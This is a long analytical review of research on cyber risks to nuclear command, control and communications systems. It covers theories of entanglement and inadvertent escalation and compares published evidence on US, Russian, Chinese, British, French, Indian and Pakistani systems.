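### Attacks on shared systems

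Acton's best-known contribution is his 2018 article "Escalation through Entanglement", in *International Security*. He and two Chinese colleagues at Carnegie made the argument more briefly in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao 2018). They use "entanglement" slightly more broadly than most writers do, to include any threat from non-nuclear weapons to nuclear forces.

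Academic arguments about shared systems start from the premise that China, Russia and the United States all seem to plan attacks on each other's sensors and communications in a conventional war. Many of these systems also serve nuclear forces, so an attacker who wants only to win the conventional war may damage the enemy's nuclear command system. This could lead to nuclear use in three ways.

One risk is crisis instability, in which a government fears that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it acts quickly. American attacks on shared Chinese or Russian systems could create this fear. The government might respond with less than a full launch, such as by moving its missiles out of their bases or issuing threats, which Washington could take for preparations to fire. In an extreme case, it might use a few nuclear weapons to shock the United States into stopping.

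The United States is less afraid of losing its whole arsenal, but it could still misread an attack. China might attack American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional missile defences. Because the same satellites warn of nuclear attack and support the defence of the American homeland, Washington might conclude that China was about to use nuclear weapons. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning".

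The remaining danger, the "damage-limitation window", can arise even if Washington reads the situation correctly. American strategy includes destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible if a nuclear war starts, and finding mobile missiles requires good sensors and communications. Washington might see that China was fighting a conventional war, yet worry about losing the means to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. It would then feel pressure to act while it still could.

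An attack on a shared satellite can be worrying and still leave a nuclear strike much less likely than not. In a hypothetical conventional war, American leaders put the chance that the enemy is planning a nuclear strike at 10 per cent. An enemy planning one would attack the satellites nine times in ten, while an enemy with only conventional aims would attack them three times in ten. If an attack comes, the chance that the enemy is planning a nuclear strike rises to 25 per cent (0.09 divided by 0.36).

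If the satellites had no conventional role, an enemy with only conventional aims might attack them one time in a hundred, thirty times less often than if they also served conventional forces. An attack would then raise the estimate to about 91 per cent. Sharing equipment makes such attacks more common, but it should also make each one less alarming. The danger from misreading an attack depends on whether leaders take this into account when they have little time and the satellites that might reassure them have stopped working.

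Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, expects new weapons to increase the risk. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which fly at very high speed within the atmosphere. If the United States deploys gliders without nuclear warheads, it will have a new reason to attack Russia's early-warning satellites in a conventional war, where they may have played no part before. He also notes that the United States has saved money since the Cold War by keeping less spare equipment in its nuclear command system. He thinks similar risks are highly likely between any two nuclear-armed states, but acknowledges that he has researched only the United States with Russia and with China.

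### Doubts about entanglement

Kroenig and Massa (Atlantic Council, 2021) question whether entanglement is this dangerous. Sceptics can point out that nuclear-armed states have shared bases, aircraft and communications for decades without a nuclear launch. A government that suspects a nuclear attack also has strong reasons to wait for better evidence, particularly if its submarines can retaliate later. Russia's restraint after Ukraine attacked its nuclear-capable bombers in 2025 is consistent with this. But none of this evidence comes from a large war between the United States and China or Russia, the case that worries Acton. The argument about waiting is stronger than the argument from past experience, at least for the United States, though it is weaker for a country that doubts its forces would survive.

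Three Russian experts raised a narrower objection in a Carnegie Endowment (2017) volume, arguing that command systems for long-range nuclear forces are isolated and well protected, so cyberattacks probably can't reach them. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with their statement that secrecy made it impossible to say anything even remotely specific about the subject. They also accepted that the radio links to early-warning satellites are more exposed, and that an attacker who used them to create a false warning could start an unintended nuclear war. Their objection doesn't affect much of Acton's argument, because the systems that most concern him are often the shared ones at the edge of the nuclear network.

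Acton and colleagues report that officials and experts in China and Russia generally don't regard unintended escalation as a serious risk. They argue that this belief makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who hold it won't take precautions and may assume that an ambiguous attack was deliberate. That could be true, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because both worry and calm among officials count as evidence of danger.

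### Spying, stray code and mistaken blame

Cyber operations create problems that missiles and bombs don't. Acton identifies three ways a government could wrongly conclude that a rival was carrying out a cyberattack on its nuclear forces.

A government might mistake cyber spying for an attack, a danger that the American and Russian specialists in the NTI's dialogue also recognised. Nuclear-armed states have defensive reasons to watch each other's forces, especially in a crisis. But a government that finds spying code in its network learns that some of its defences have failed, whereas it may never know whether a satellite has seen through its camouflage. Its experts may not finish analysing the code before its leaders must decide how to respond. Even if the code can only collect information, someone could use the same weakness to install more harmful code.

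Code aimed at a conventional network might also spread by accident into a nuclear one. It is much harder to predict where code will spread than where a stray bomb will land. Even completely separating the two networks might not prevent this. Separation would also be hard to achieve, because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and these are a possible point of contact between the networks.

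Finally, the victim might blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it found that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. The case shows how officials in a crisis can wrongly suspect their current adversary. It is weaker evidence that a false accusation would lead to war, since officials found the real culprits. Lindsay also doubts that a victim would easily make this mistake after an intrusion into a nuclear command system, because so few states could get into one.

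Acton adds that a government may wrongly believe it has suffered a cyberattack. A false missile warning is proved false when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event disproves a suspected intrusion. Operators may even prefer to blame a hacker for a broken system if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. In peacetime, fear of interference could lead a government to remove the electronic locks on its weapons or let lower-ranking officers order their use. Either step would protect its ability to retaliate but increase the risk of unauthorised launch.

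The two theories differ most over what happens when the victim discovers the intrusion. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that discovery may calm a crisis, because a government that learns it is weaker than it thought has a reason to compromise. Acton argues that discovery often starts the danger. Each side accepts that the other's outcome is possible. But Acton considers the kind of deliberate interference in the cyber commitment problem less serious than the misunderstandings he describes, while Lindsay ranks it the most dangerous. Acton's cases seem more likely to arise, since they need only an intrusion and a frightened government, not an intrusion that disables most of a country's retaliation and stays hidden throughout a crisis.

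### What past restraint shows

Most research on actual cyber operations is less alarming. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews large collections of cases, surveys and wargames, and finds that cyber operations are not generally associated with more violent crises. Their effects are often temporary, and people seem to react to them less emotionally than to other attacks.

This evidence is useful, but it comes mostly from operations unrelated to nuclear command. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests why the pattern might not hold in a crisis. In calm times, states may hack each other as a substitute for fighting, which relieves pressure. When crises are frequent, they may be tempted to hack more aggressively, and the victims may be less willing to treat the hacking as merely a release of pressure. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*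 (2020) examines whether discovering an intruder could provoke the use of force between the United States and China. After considering how leaders on both sides think and how their cyber forces work, the study concludes only that the danger "cannot be dismissed." This conclusion is reasonable, but many very small risks would meet the same standard.

A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, addresses the disagreement by applying network theory to nuclear forces, and argues that a network's layout matters. If a network has a few large hubs and few routes between them, losing one hub can disable much of the system. A network with many small nodes and many routes is harder to knock out but costs more and is harder to control. The article considers layout together with whether the network also serves conventional forces. It calls nuclear use "inadvertent" if it is an unintended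 result of a conventional war, and "accidental" if nobody chose to use the weapon.

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest risk of inadvertent use | Highest risk of accidental use |
| Separate | Highest risk of deliberate use | Hardest to knock out, but least efficient and most expensive |

The bottom left of the table points to a problem with simply separating nuclear from conventional systems. An attacker facing a separate network with a few hubs knows exactly what it is hitting and can expect a large effect, so a first strike looks more attractive. Separation reduces the misunderstandings that worry Acton, but it could make A's gamble in the earlier example more tempting. The table presents hypotheses, not measured rates, and the article supports them mainly with the known structure of American forces.

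It also ranks kinds of attack. Disabling one sensor should do little harm, because modern warning systems draw on so many. False data at the centres that combine sensor readings would be more dangerous. Operators who found it might then distrust everything they saw, which is a newer form of common-mode failure.

### Old problems or new ones

Futter (2016) takes a more moderate position in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London. He argues that cyber threats complicate the old difficulties of nuclear command but do not fundamentally transform them. False warnings, short decision times and the conflict between readiness and safety all predate concerns about hacking. He also does not expect cyberattacks to replace nuclear weapons as the ultimate guarantee of a state's security, and notes that even Stuxnet killed nobody and did limited damage.

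Part of this conclusion follows from how Futter defines the problem. He includes equipment, badly written software and the people who use computers, as well as attacks through networks. His definition therefore covers the faulty chip of 1980, even though nobody attacked anything. This is useful because the best-documented failures are included, but it also makes it harder to say how much of the risk comes from hostile states, or whether that part is growing.

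Futter's 2018 book, *Hacking the Bomb*, develops the argument and separates attempts to cause a launch or explosion, which would appeal mainly to terrorists, from attempts to stop weapons working, which would appeal mainly to states. Gartzke and Lindsay deal almost entirely with the second kind. They could fairly object that Futter understates what is new about it, since an intruder may now be able to weaken a country's deterrent from far away, in peacetime and without its knowledge. Canopy Wing suggests that at least the ambition to do this is old.

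Herbert Lin, a physicist who works on cyber policy at Stanford University, published a book in 2021 with the same title as Futter's paper. Lin focuses more on engineering than on crisis bargaining, and he covers the whole American nuclear enterprise, including both weapons production and command. He worries that military users keep asking for more functions in new systems, because each function adds software and complex software is harder to secure. Connections between nuclear and conventional systems add to the problem. In one of his scenarios, as in the NTI's supply-chain case, an adversary claims to have put malicious code in American nuclear systems. Under Gartzke and Lindsay's theory, this claim could be a bluff.

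Lin's preference for simpler systems with fewer connections is sensible where a new function adds little to nuclear command. It is harder to apply to communications, because a simpler network may have fewer routes for sending an order. A government that wanted nuclear links that were separate from conventional ones but still hard to knock out would have to build and maintain several, each used only for nuclear command.

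## The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France in the studies

The damage a cyberattack could do to a country's nuclear command depends on how that country has built its system, so it can't be determined from general theories alone. Some governments reveal far more about their systems than others.

In January 2019 fifty specialists in nuclear command met at Stanford University. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) summarised the discussion in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*. They count fourteen states with NC3 systems, five more than have nuclear weapons, presumably because five NATO members host American bombs. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation in California, then published papers on individual countries. The series is the nearest thing to the nine-country study that Chatham House wanted, but its papers mainly explain who commands the weapons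 and how, and they are now seven years old.

### The United States

Larsen's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) profiles the American system for Nautilus. Researchers depend on such papers less for the United States than for other countries, because the US government publishes budget documents, some of its auditors' findings and a handbook on its nuclear forces. Officials describe two layers of NC3. An everyday network handles warning data and routine traffic, and a smaller, tougher one, which they call the "thin line", is meant to keep the president in touch with the forces during and after a nuclear attack.

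Parts of both layers are very old. Until 2019 one of the networks that carry launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. The E-4B aircraft, converted Boeing 747s that serve as flying command posts, date from the 1970s. *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the air force awarded a contract worth up to $984 million in June 2026 to continue modernising them. The work could run until June 2037, when the aircraft will be about 60 years old.

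The land-based missiles are also waiting for replacements. Their successor, Sentinel, includes new launch centres and communications for the missile fields, so a delay to the missile also keeps old command equipment in use. The Pentagon withdrew one of the programme's main approvals during a review of its rising cost. Losey (2026) reported in February, in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, that officials expected to make a new decision by the end of the year.

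Old equipment isn't necessarily easier to attack; floppy disks, for example, have no internet connection. The problem may be the decade or more in which old and new equipment have to work together. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, a joint study by American and Chinese specialists, that such systems have been changed piecemeal so many times that even the few people with full clearance struggle to understand them.

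Satellites are the other main concern. The United States relies on a fairly small number of them for early warning and for messages to its nuclear forces, and many also serve conventional forces. One solution is to spread this work across more satellites. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, quote General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400.

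His reasoning is sound for missile attacks but less so for cyberattacks. Four hundred satellites of the same design would probably run the same software and take instructions from the same few ground stations, so a single flaw could affect them all. The 2022 attack on Viasat's customers worked in roughly this way, by misusing the system that managed the modems. Spreading nuclear messages across hundreds of satellites that do other work would also increase entanglement.

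The Pentagon is also working to link the sensors and communications of all the armed services in a project called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Levite and colleagues note that defence officials have described this project as "intertwined" with NC3. It might give commanders more routes for sending an order, but it would also give intruders more entry points and make it harder for foreign governments to tell which parts are used for nuclear command.

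American officials have been fairly open about not knowing how secure their nuclear command system is. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that most nuclear systems had never been fully tested against the most capable cyber attackers. James Cartwright, a former commander of the American nuclear forces, argued in 2015 that the command system was open to intrusion and that a false warning could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In 2019 the House Armed Services Committee proposed requiring the Pentagon to plan how to keep the system working under attack.

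It is less clear how many attackers could exploit these weaknesses. Dunnmon (2016) argues that cheap computing power, easier access to space and the spread of knowledge online have reduced the technical lead that states once had. Lindsay thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to get into a rival's system, despite the difficulties he describes. The American evidence partly supports both views, since it shows that weaknesses exist but not that anyone has reached the most important parts.

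The evidence on the United States is much better than the evidence on the other four countries. The American system has the most published weaknesses, but this may only be because it has been examined most thoroughly, and it doesn't show that the system is the most vulnerable.

### Russia

Much of what outsiders know about Russian nuclear command dates from the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when former officers could talk more freely. Researchers believe the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal for authorising a launch. Public accounts don't settle whether any one of them could authorise one alone.

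The Soviet Union planned mainly to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book on Russian forces edited by Pavel Podvig. Russia kept this option, but its military doctrine also allowed it to strike first if an enemy attacked key parts of its early-warning or command systems. Russia's published nuclear policies of 2020 and 2024 contain a similar condition, which covers action against critical government or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The text doesn't specify the means, so a cyberattack could qualify.

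Russian leaders have not applied the condition literally. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a large early-warning radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia had other radars, and Ukraine has no nuclear missiles for them to detect. An unexplained failure of several radars at once, during a confrontation with the United States, would be much more alarming.

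Acton argues that the United States might attack Russia's early-warning radars in a conventional war to protect its own satellites, because the radars also track objects in space and could help Russia attack satellites. Russia might interpret this as the start of a nuclear attack.

Russia's old early-warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and Russia launched the first of the new generation that November. For most of the year it had to rely on radars alone, so it could not have confirmed a warning with two independent kinds of sensor. This loss was worse than the losses in most cyber scenarios, and it was caused by aging satellites and delays in replacing them.

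Imported electronics are another possible weakness. In 2022 researchers from the Royal United Services Institute examined Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine and found many Western-made components, including some in the Kh-101 cruise missile, which has a nuclear version. Russia therefore depends on foreign chips in weapons closely related to nuclear ones. The finds don't show what is inside Russian command posts, where designers may have been stricter about foreign parts. Like the North Korean rocket debris, they also aren't evidence of tampering. But smuggling makes tampering easier, because a buyer who gets chips through middlemen in several countries can't easily check where they have been.

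The frankest Russian admission dates from January 1997, when the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, wrote to President Yeltsin that the command bunkers and early-warning system were falling apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* quotes the letter: "No one today can guarantee the reliability of our control systems". Rodionov wanted more money for the armed forces, so he had a motive to exaggerate, and Russia has since replaced much of the equipment he complained about.

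Later Russian statements are more general. Levite and colleagues find strong evidence that Russian defence officials worry about cyberattacks on their command system. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Nautilus, 2019), Ryabikhin is more concerned with human error, technical failure and the lack of contact between the American and Russian armed forces. Contact has become even scarcer since Russia invaded Ukraine. The three Russian experts who told Carnegie in 2017 that the central command links were well isolated may have been right, but nobody outside Russia can check their claim.

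### Perimeter, the Russian back-up

Soviet leaders feared that an American attack might kill them before they could order a response, so in the mid-1980s the Soviet Union brought into service a back-up system, Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Its main component is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to any surviving missiles.

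Writers disagree about what it would take to launch these rockets. When Bruce Blair brought the system to public attention in 1993, an American newspaper ran his article under a headline about a doomsday machine. Many popular accounts still describe a computer that could start a nuclear war by itself.

According to Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, the leadership would first have to switch the system on, presumably in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and ground tremors, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would make the final decision. Yarynich said the designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership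 rejected it.

Yarynich's account is more convincing because he knew the system directly, but he was describing equipment from the 1980s. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, and Viktor Esin, the retired general who later took part in the NTI's dialogue, said in 2018 that it had been improved. Neither statement settles whether officers still make the final decision.

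Whether Perimeter is fully automatic affects what a cyberattack could do. An attacker who cut the links to the General Staff would meet one of the system's conditions. In Yarynich's version, the attacker would also have to falsify readings from several kinds of sensor while the leadership had the system switched on, and then deceive the officers in the bunker. A fully automatic version would have no officers to deceive. If the sensors all reported through one computer, a common-mode failure there could be enough.

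Yarynich thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, since leaders who trusted it could wait when a warning looked doubtful. This is a good argument and an unusual one, as most writers on the subject treat automation as a danger. But it depends entirely on that trust, because a leader who suspected that someone had tampered with Perimeter would again feel pressure to fire early.

### China

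China's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, controls its nuclear weapons. Kania (2025), in a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes the networks that carry military orders, which rely mainly on fibre-optic cable, supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio. China built much of this alongside its civilian networks, under a policy of integrating the two. Buried cable is hard to jam from a distance, so these networks are probably tougher than ones that relied mainly on satellites.

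The most detailed public account of Chinese NC3 is probably a 2024 study by Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force. It draws on Chinese-language sources and on Cunningham's Nautilus paper, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*. This kind of research is good at showing what Chinese officers think a command system needs, but weaker on what missile units have installed, because a military textbook may describe an aim rather than equipment in use. The study covers organisation and equipment more than cyber exposure, which outsiders can hardly judge from published writing.

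For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, so a false warning was unlikely to cause a launch. The Pentagon believes that China now wants to be able to fire once it detects an attack, a form of launch on warning called early-warning counterstrike.

The evidence on China comes mainly from the Pentagon's report to Congress of 23 December 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* repeats its main findings. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, and has probably added two early-warning satellites. The satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the attack while the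 missiles are still thousands of kilometres away.

If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive, an alert four minutes after launch would leave Chinese leaders 26 minutes to check the warning, decide and get an order through. If a submarine-launched missile took 15 minutes, they would have 11. Radar confirmation would use up some of that time. China now appears to have both kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires, but it has not said whether both must detect an attack before it alerts its leaders.

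China is beginning to face a danger that the United States and Russia have faced since the Cold War, and its officers have much less experience with false alarms. Faster warning also has a benefit, because a government that no longer fears losing its missiles on the ground has less reason to panic over an intruder in its networks. Which effect is larger for China depends on how cautious its procedures are, and it publishes nothing about them.

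China's mixing of nuclear and conventional forces adds to the problem. Its Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, including the DF-26, which can carry either type of warhead. Levite and colleagues think China may already use a single command system for both. If so, an American cyber operation against conventional missiles could accidentally reach the nuclear force.

These are estimates by China's main rival, and the Pentagon often qualifies them with "likely" and "probably". Its report is also shorter than it used to be. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that it now concentrates on new information, so the Pentagon has not necessarily withdrawn claims that appeared only in earlier editions. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, ranks its maps and charts among the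 most informative in the 25 editions so far.

The Chinese government describes its military cyber units as defensive and declines to discuss offensive operations. Chinese scholars write about cyberattacks and nuclear stability, but mostly using foreign examples such as Stuxnet.

### What American and Chinese specialists agreed on

Specialists from the two countries wrote the 2021 Carnegie study together to try to get around this silence. The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began the project in 2017 and held four working meetings in Washington and Beijing, two larger seminars in China, and more than ten online sessions. The two teams translated and corrected the English and Chinese texts word by word.

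Each team also consulted people with inside experience. The American team consulted Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, among others. The Chinese team consulted scholars from the armed forces' National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear warheads. The paper uses only public information, and its authors state that they don't know what either country could do to the other's NC3.

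The teams first listed the tasks any nuclear command system must perform, such as warning of an attack, carrying orders and keeping control of the weapons at all times. They then considered how a digital incident could interfere with each task by making data unavailable, altering it or exposing it, and chose the four types of scenario that worried them most.

| Scenario | Why it is dangerous |
|---|---|
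| Spying inside the core of a rival's NC3 | The victim may see preparation for an attack |
| Spying on shared or supporting systems, such as power supplies | The spies may not know that the system has a nuclear role |
| Attacking shared or supporting systems for conventional reasons | The damage may reach nuclear forces, or appear aimed at them |
| Suspicion during a crisis | The victim may blame a rival for a malfunction or mistake |

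None of the four scenarios involves a deliberate attempt to damage a nuclear weapon or block a nuclear order. The study accepts that deliberate attacks would be very serious and that accidental effects are not the greatest challenge to stability between the two countries. It concentrates on accidents because both governments want to avoid them. This is sensible for a study meant to encourage cooperation, but the scenarios should not be read as a ranking of the dangers.

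Two of the four scenarios involve spying, which Acton also thinks a victim could mistake for an attack. The authors add that the temptation to spy is strong because access to a rival's command system could reassure a state that the rival wasn't preparing to launch. They quote an experienced cyber operator's remark that "when you are in, you are in" to explain why the victim would still worry.

The Chinese and American participants misread each other. The Chinese believed their country was much weaker than the United States in cyberspace, and assumed American officials understood that China, with its small arsenal, did not intend to disarm the United States. They could therefore underestimate how threatening Chinese spying would look in Washington. The Americans doubted that China was so weak or so restrained. They also worried that China's military and intelligence agencies worked in such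 isolation that its leaders might not know what their own hackers were doing.

The assumption about China's arsenal is now less reliable. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and in the low 600s by 2024. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States, but American officials are now less likely to accept the size of its arsenal as proof of its intentions.

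The teams disagreed about whether the two governments should promise not to intrude into each other's core NC3. They considered three versions of the promise. The governments could agree on a general description of the core systems, or each could give the other a list of its own core systems. In the third version, a government that detected an intruder in a core system could tell the other government, which would be expected to withdraw.

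The Chinese participants generally welcomed such a promise, while most of the Americans thought it unwise or impractical. This fits what each side believed about the balance of power, since a country that thinks it is weaker has more to gain from a ban. The Americans also had a point about practicality, because a list of core systems would show a dishonest rival where to look, and notifying an intruder would reveal that it had been detected, and perhaps how. But the third version reveals less than the others and might be worth trying after an intrusion that both sides already knew about.

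The roles were reversed on a proposal that each government take responsibility for hackers working from its territory or under its influence. The Americans wanted this, and the Chinese doubted that it was feasible in the political climate. The teams found it easier to agree that senior officials should review the technical, legal, intelligence and political consequences of cyber operations before approving them. Each government could do this alone and in secret, so it would require no trust, but outsiders could not tell whether it was happening.

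The study is good evidence of what well-connected specialists in both countries feared, and it is better than most because the two sides had to agree on the wording. It reveals very little about specific weaknesses in either system.

### Britain

All of Britain's own nuclear weapons are on its four missile submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. In 2025 the government said it would also buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, though the United States would keep control of the bombs.

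Gower's Nautilus paper, *United Kingdom* (2019), describes a command system that exists to serve the submarine on patrol. Messages can travel by several paths and radio frequencies, with fall-back systems and dedicated encryption. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence. He knows the subject better than think-tank researchers do, but he also helped to run the system he describes.

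Britain's system is simpler than the American one in that it has no silos an enemy could destroy in the first half-hour, so the prime minister would be under less pressure to act on a warning. Each submarine also carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister has written what the captain should do if an attack has destroyed the government. As with Russia's Perimeter system, killing the leadership or cutting its communications might therefore not prevent retaliation. However, a captain who lost contact would have to work out whether the country had been destroyed or its transmitters had only stopped working.

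A submarine on patrol receives messages but tries to send none, so the open question is how exposed it is in dock, which Unal and Lewis raised. Contractors build and repair the boats over many years, and HMS Vanguard spent more than seven years in its last major refit. During such work, crews replace equipment, suppliers deliver software, and many people come and go. The American companies and depots that build and service the Trident missiles are part of the same supply chain.

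In 2024 the Telegraph reported that software developers in Belarus, and one in Russia, had worked on an internal website for the staff of Rolls-Royce Submarines, which makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. The website was not part of a submarine, and no evidence has emerged that anyone used it to steal information or plant code. But it could have held useful details about the staff, and a subcontractor had passed the work to people whom British officials would never have approved. This is the weakness in long supply chains that Unal and Lewis described.

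Des Browne, a co-chair of the NTI's study group, has called for a complete cybersecurity assessment of Trident. If the British government has carried one out, it hasn't published the results, and the public argument over whether anyone could hack Trident has continued.

British ministers usually confirm who can authorise nuclear use but disclose little else. The UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* reports that, after Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British weapons. In practice, even that rule can be unclear. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that when Boris Johnson was seriously ill in 2020, the BBC asked the minister Michael Gove whether the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab,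 had taken over the power to order nuclear use. Gove said he could not talk about national security. The article considers it unlikely that the pandemic could have crippled British nuclear command, which seems right, but such a week would appeal to an enemy planning to spread confusion.

Concern about British dockyards and suppliers is reasonable, but it is based on how such work is generally done and on a few incidents only loosely connected to the programme. No public study has examined the submarines, their software or the dockyards.

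### France

France has four submarines with nuclear missiles, as well as aircraft that carry nuclear cruise missiles. It developed its weapons and command system without relying on the United States, so a fault in American equipment is less likely to affect France than Britain. For the same reason, researchers can't use American documents to fill gaps in the French record, as they often do for Britain.

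In France, the president alone can order nuclear use. Rocha (2024), in a paper from the University of Lyon, describes the forces as firmly under the head of state's control. She argues that France should consider the risk of escalation when it plans changes to NC3, and that doing so could strengthen its deterrent and reduce the chance of nuclear war. Her concerns include entanglement, new technology and disinformation. The paper applies the general theories to French policy but does not examine French networks.

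*France*, the Nautilus paper by Pelopidas (2019), is more critical. He questions how well the chain of command would hold up, what part military officers play in a launch order, and how presidents have handed over the codes. He also discusses accidents and close calls. He concludes that researchers know little about some key parts of the system and have conflicting accounts of others. Without knowing how an order would travel, they can say little about where an intruder might interfere with it.

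*French nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025), MR Online's reprint of a regular survey of nuclear arsenals, expresses more confidence in its analysis of the French arsenal than in the survey's work on China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The exception is command and communications, where it finds much less information about France than about the United States or Britain. France also blurs more of its territory on Google Earth than any other nuclear-armed state, although researchers can still buy clear images elsewhere.

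French suppliers are an obvious target. In July 2025 hackers published what they said was secret data from Naval Group, which builds France's submarines. The company said it had found no intrusion into its systems. The hackers may have exaggerated, as a group did in 2022 when it claimed to control Russia's satellites, or the data may have come from elsewhere. Because the episode concerned a shipbuilder, it provides no evidence about the security of launch orders.

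The more recent literature is about AI. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, covers all five countries, and Ifri, a French research institute, contributed a companion paper on France. These are among the few projects that treat France the same way as the other four, but cyber exposure is not their main subject.

No public study sets out which parts of the French system are open to a cyberattack, and the government has not acknowledged any specific weakness. France is a democracy with a free press and a parliament that votes on the nuclear budget, but outsiders know less about its nuclear command than about Russia's, which some insiders discussed more openly after the Soviet Union collapsed.

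| State | How command is built | What looks exposed | What the state has admitted | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President; many routes by land, air, sea and space | Shared satellites; links between old and new equipment | Incomplete testing; some faults found by auditors | Good on structure, partial on weaknesses |
| Russia | President and General Staff; Perimeter as back-up | Early-warning system; possibly imported parts | Serious decay in 1997; little since | Dated; relies on former officers |
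| China | Central Military Commission; mixed missile force | Growing reliance on warning; shared networks | Almost nothing | Foreign estimates and Chinese military writing |
| Britain | Prime minister; one submarine always at sea | Building, maintenance and suppliers | Who decides, but little about systems | One strong insider account; few independent checks |
| France | President; submarines and aircraft | Not established; suppliers are a likely target | No specific weakness | Thinnest of the five |

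## India, Pakistan and North Korea in the studies

India, Pakistan and North Korea together have about 420 nuclear warheads, a little over 3 per cent of the world's total. None of the three publishes anything like the American budget papers and audits. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (February 2026) finds that India has released little official information about its NC3, although it has said a good deal about military AI. The Nautilus series includes two papers from 2019, one on India by M. V. Ramana and Lauren Borja and one on Pakistan by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the organisation that runs Pakistan's arsenal. Both countries have changed their forces since then.

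### Who can order a launch in India and Pakistan

*India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, from the New Delhi policy institute IMPRI, describes a Nuclear Command Authority in which a civilian Political Council under the prime minister approves any use of nuclear weapons and the military's Strategic Forces Command carries out the order. Since 2003 India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, though it allows for nuclear retaliation against a chemical or biological attack. Like China's older policy of waiting for an attack to land, this promise should make a false warning less likely to cause a launch, if Indian leaders keep it in a crisis.

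Pakistan has made no such promise. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, explains that Pakistan threatens nuclear use in response to conventional as well as nuclear attack, and keeps the threshold vague to make up for its weaker conventional forces. Sood is a retired Indian diplomat, but he draws on a Pakistani researcher, Sitara Noor, for Pakistan's doctrine.

Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, is formally responsible for nuclear decisions. In practice the army has long had the greater influence, and a constitutional amendment in 2025 may have increased it. IANS's *Pakistan's nuclear posturing continues to raise serious security concerns* (2026) reports that the amendment gave the Chief of Defence Forces control of nuclear operations, and that no other nuclear-armed state entrusts nuclear use to one officer. IANS, an Indian news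 agency, was summarising an article critical of Pakistan. The claim also confuses command of the forces that operate the weapons with authority to order their use, and the amendment left the National Command Authority in place.

An attacker who wanted to block or forge a launch order would have to know how such orders are authorized in practice. A single commander is easier to isolate than a committee, but a committee can't make decisions if its members are unable to communicate.

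### Warheads kept apart from missiles

Analysts have long believed that India and Pakistan store their warheads separately from their missiles in peacetime. This is a good defence against a forged launch order, because people would first have to take a warhead out of storage, move it and fit it to the missile, and any of them might notice that something was wrong.

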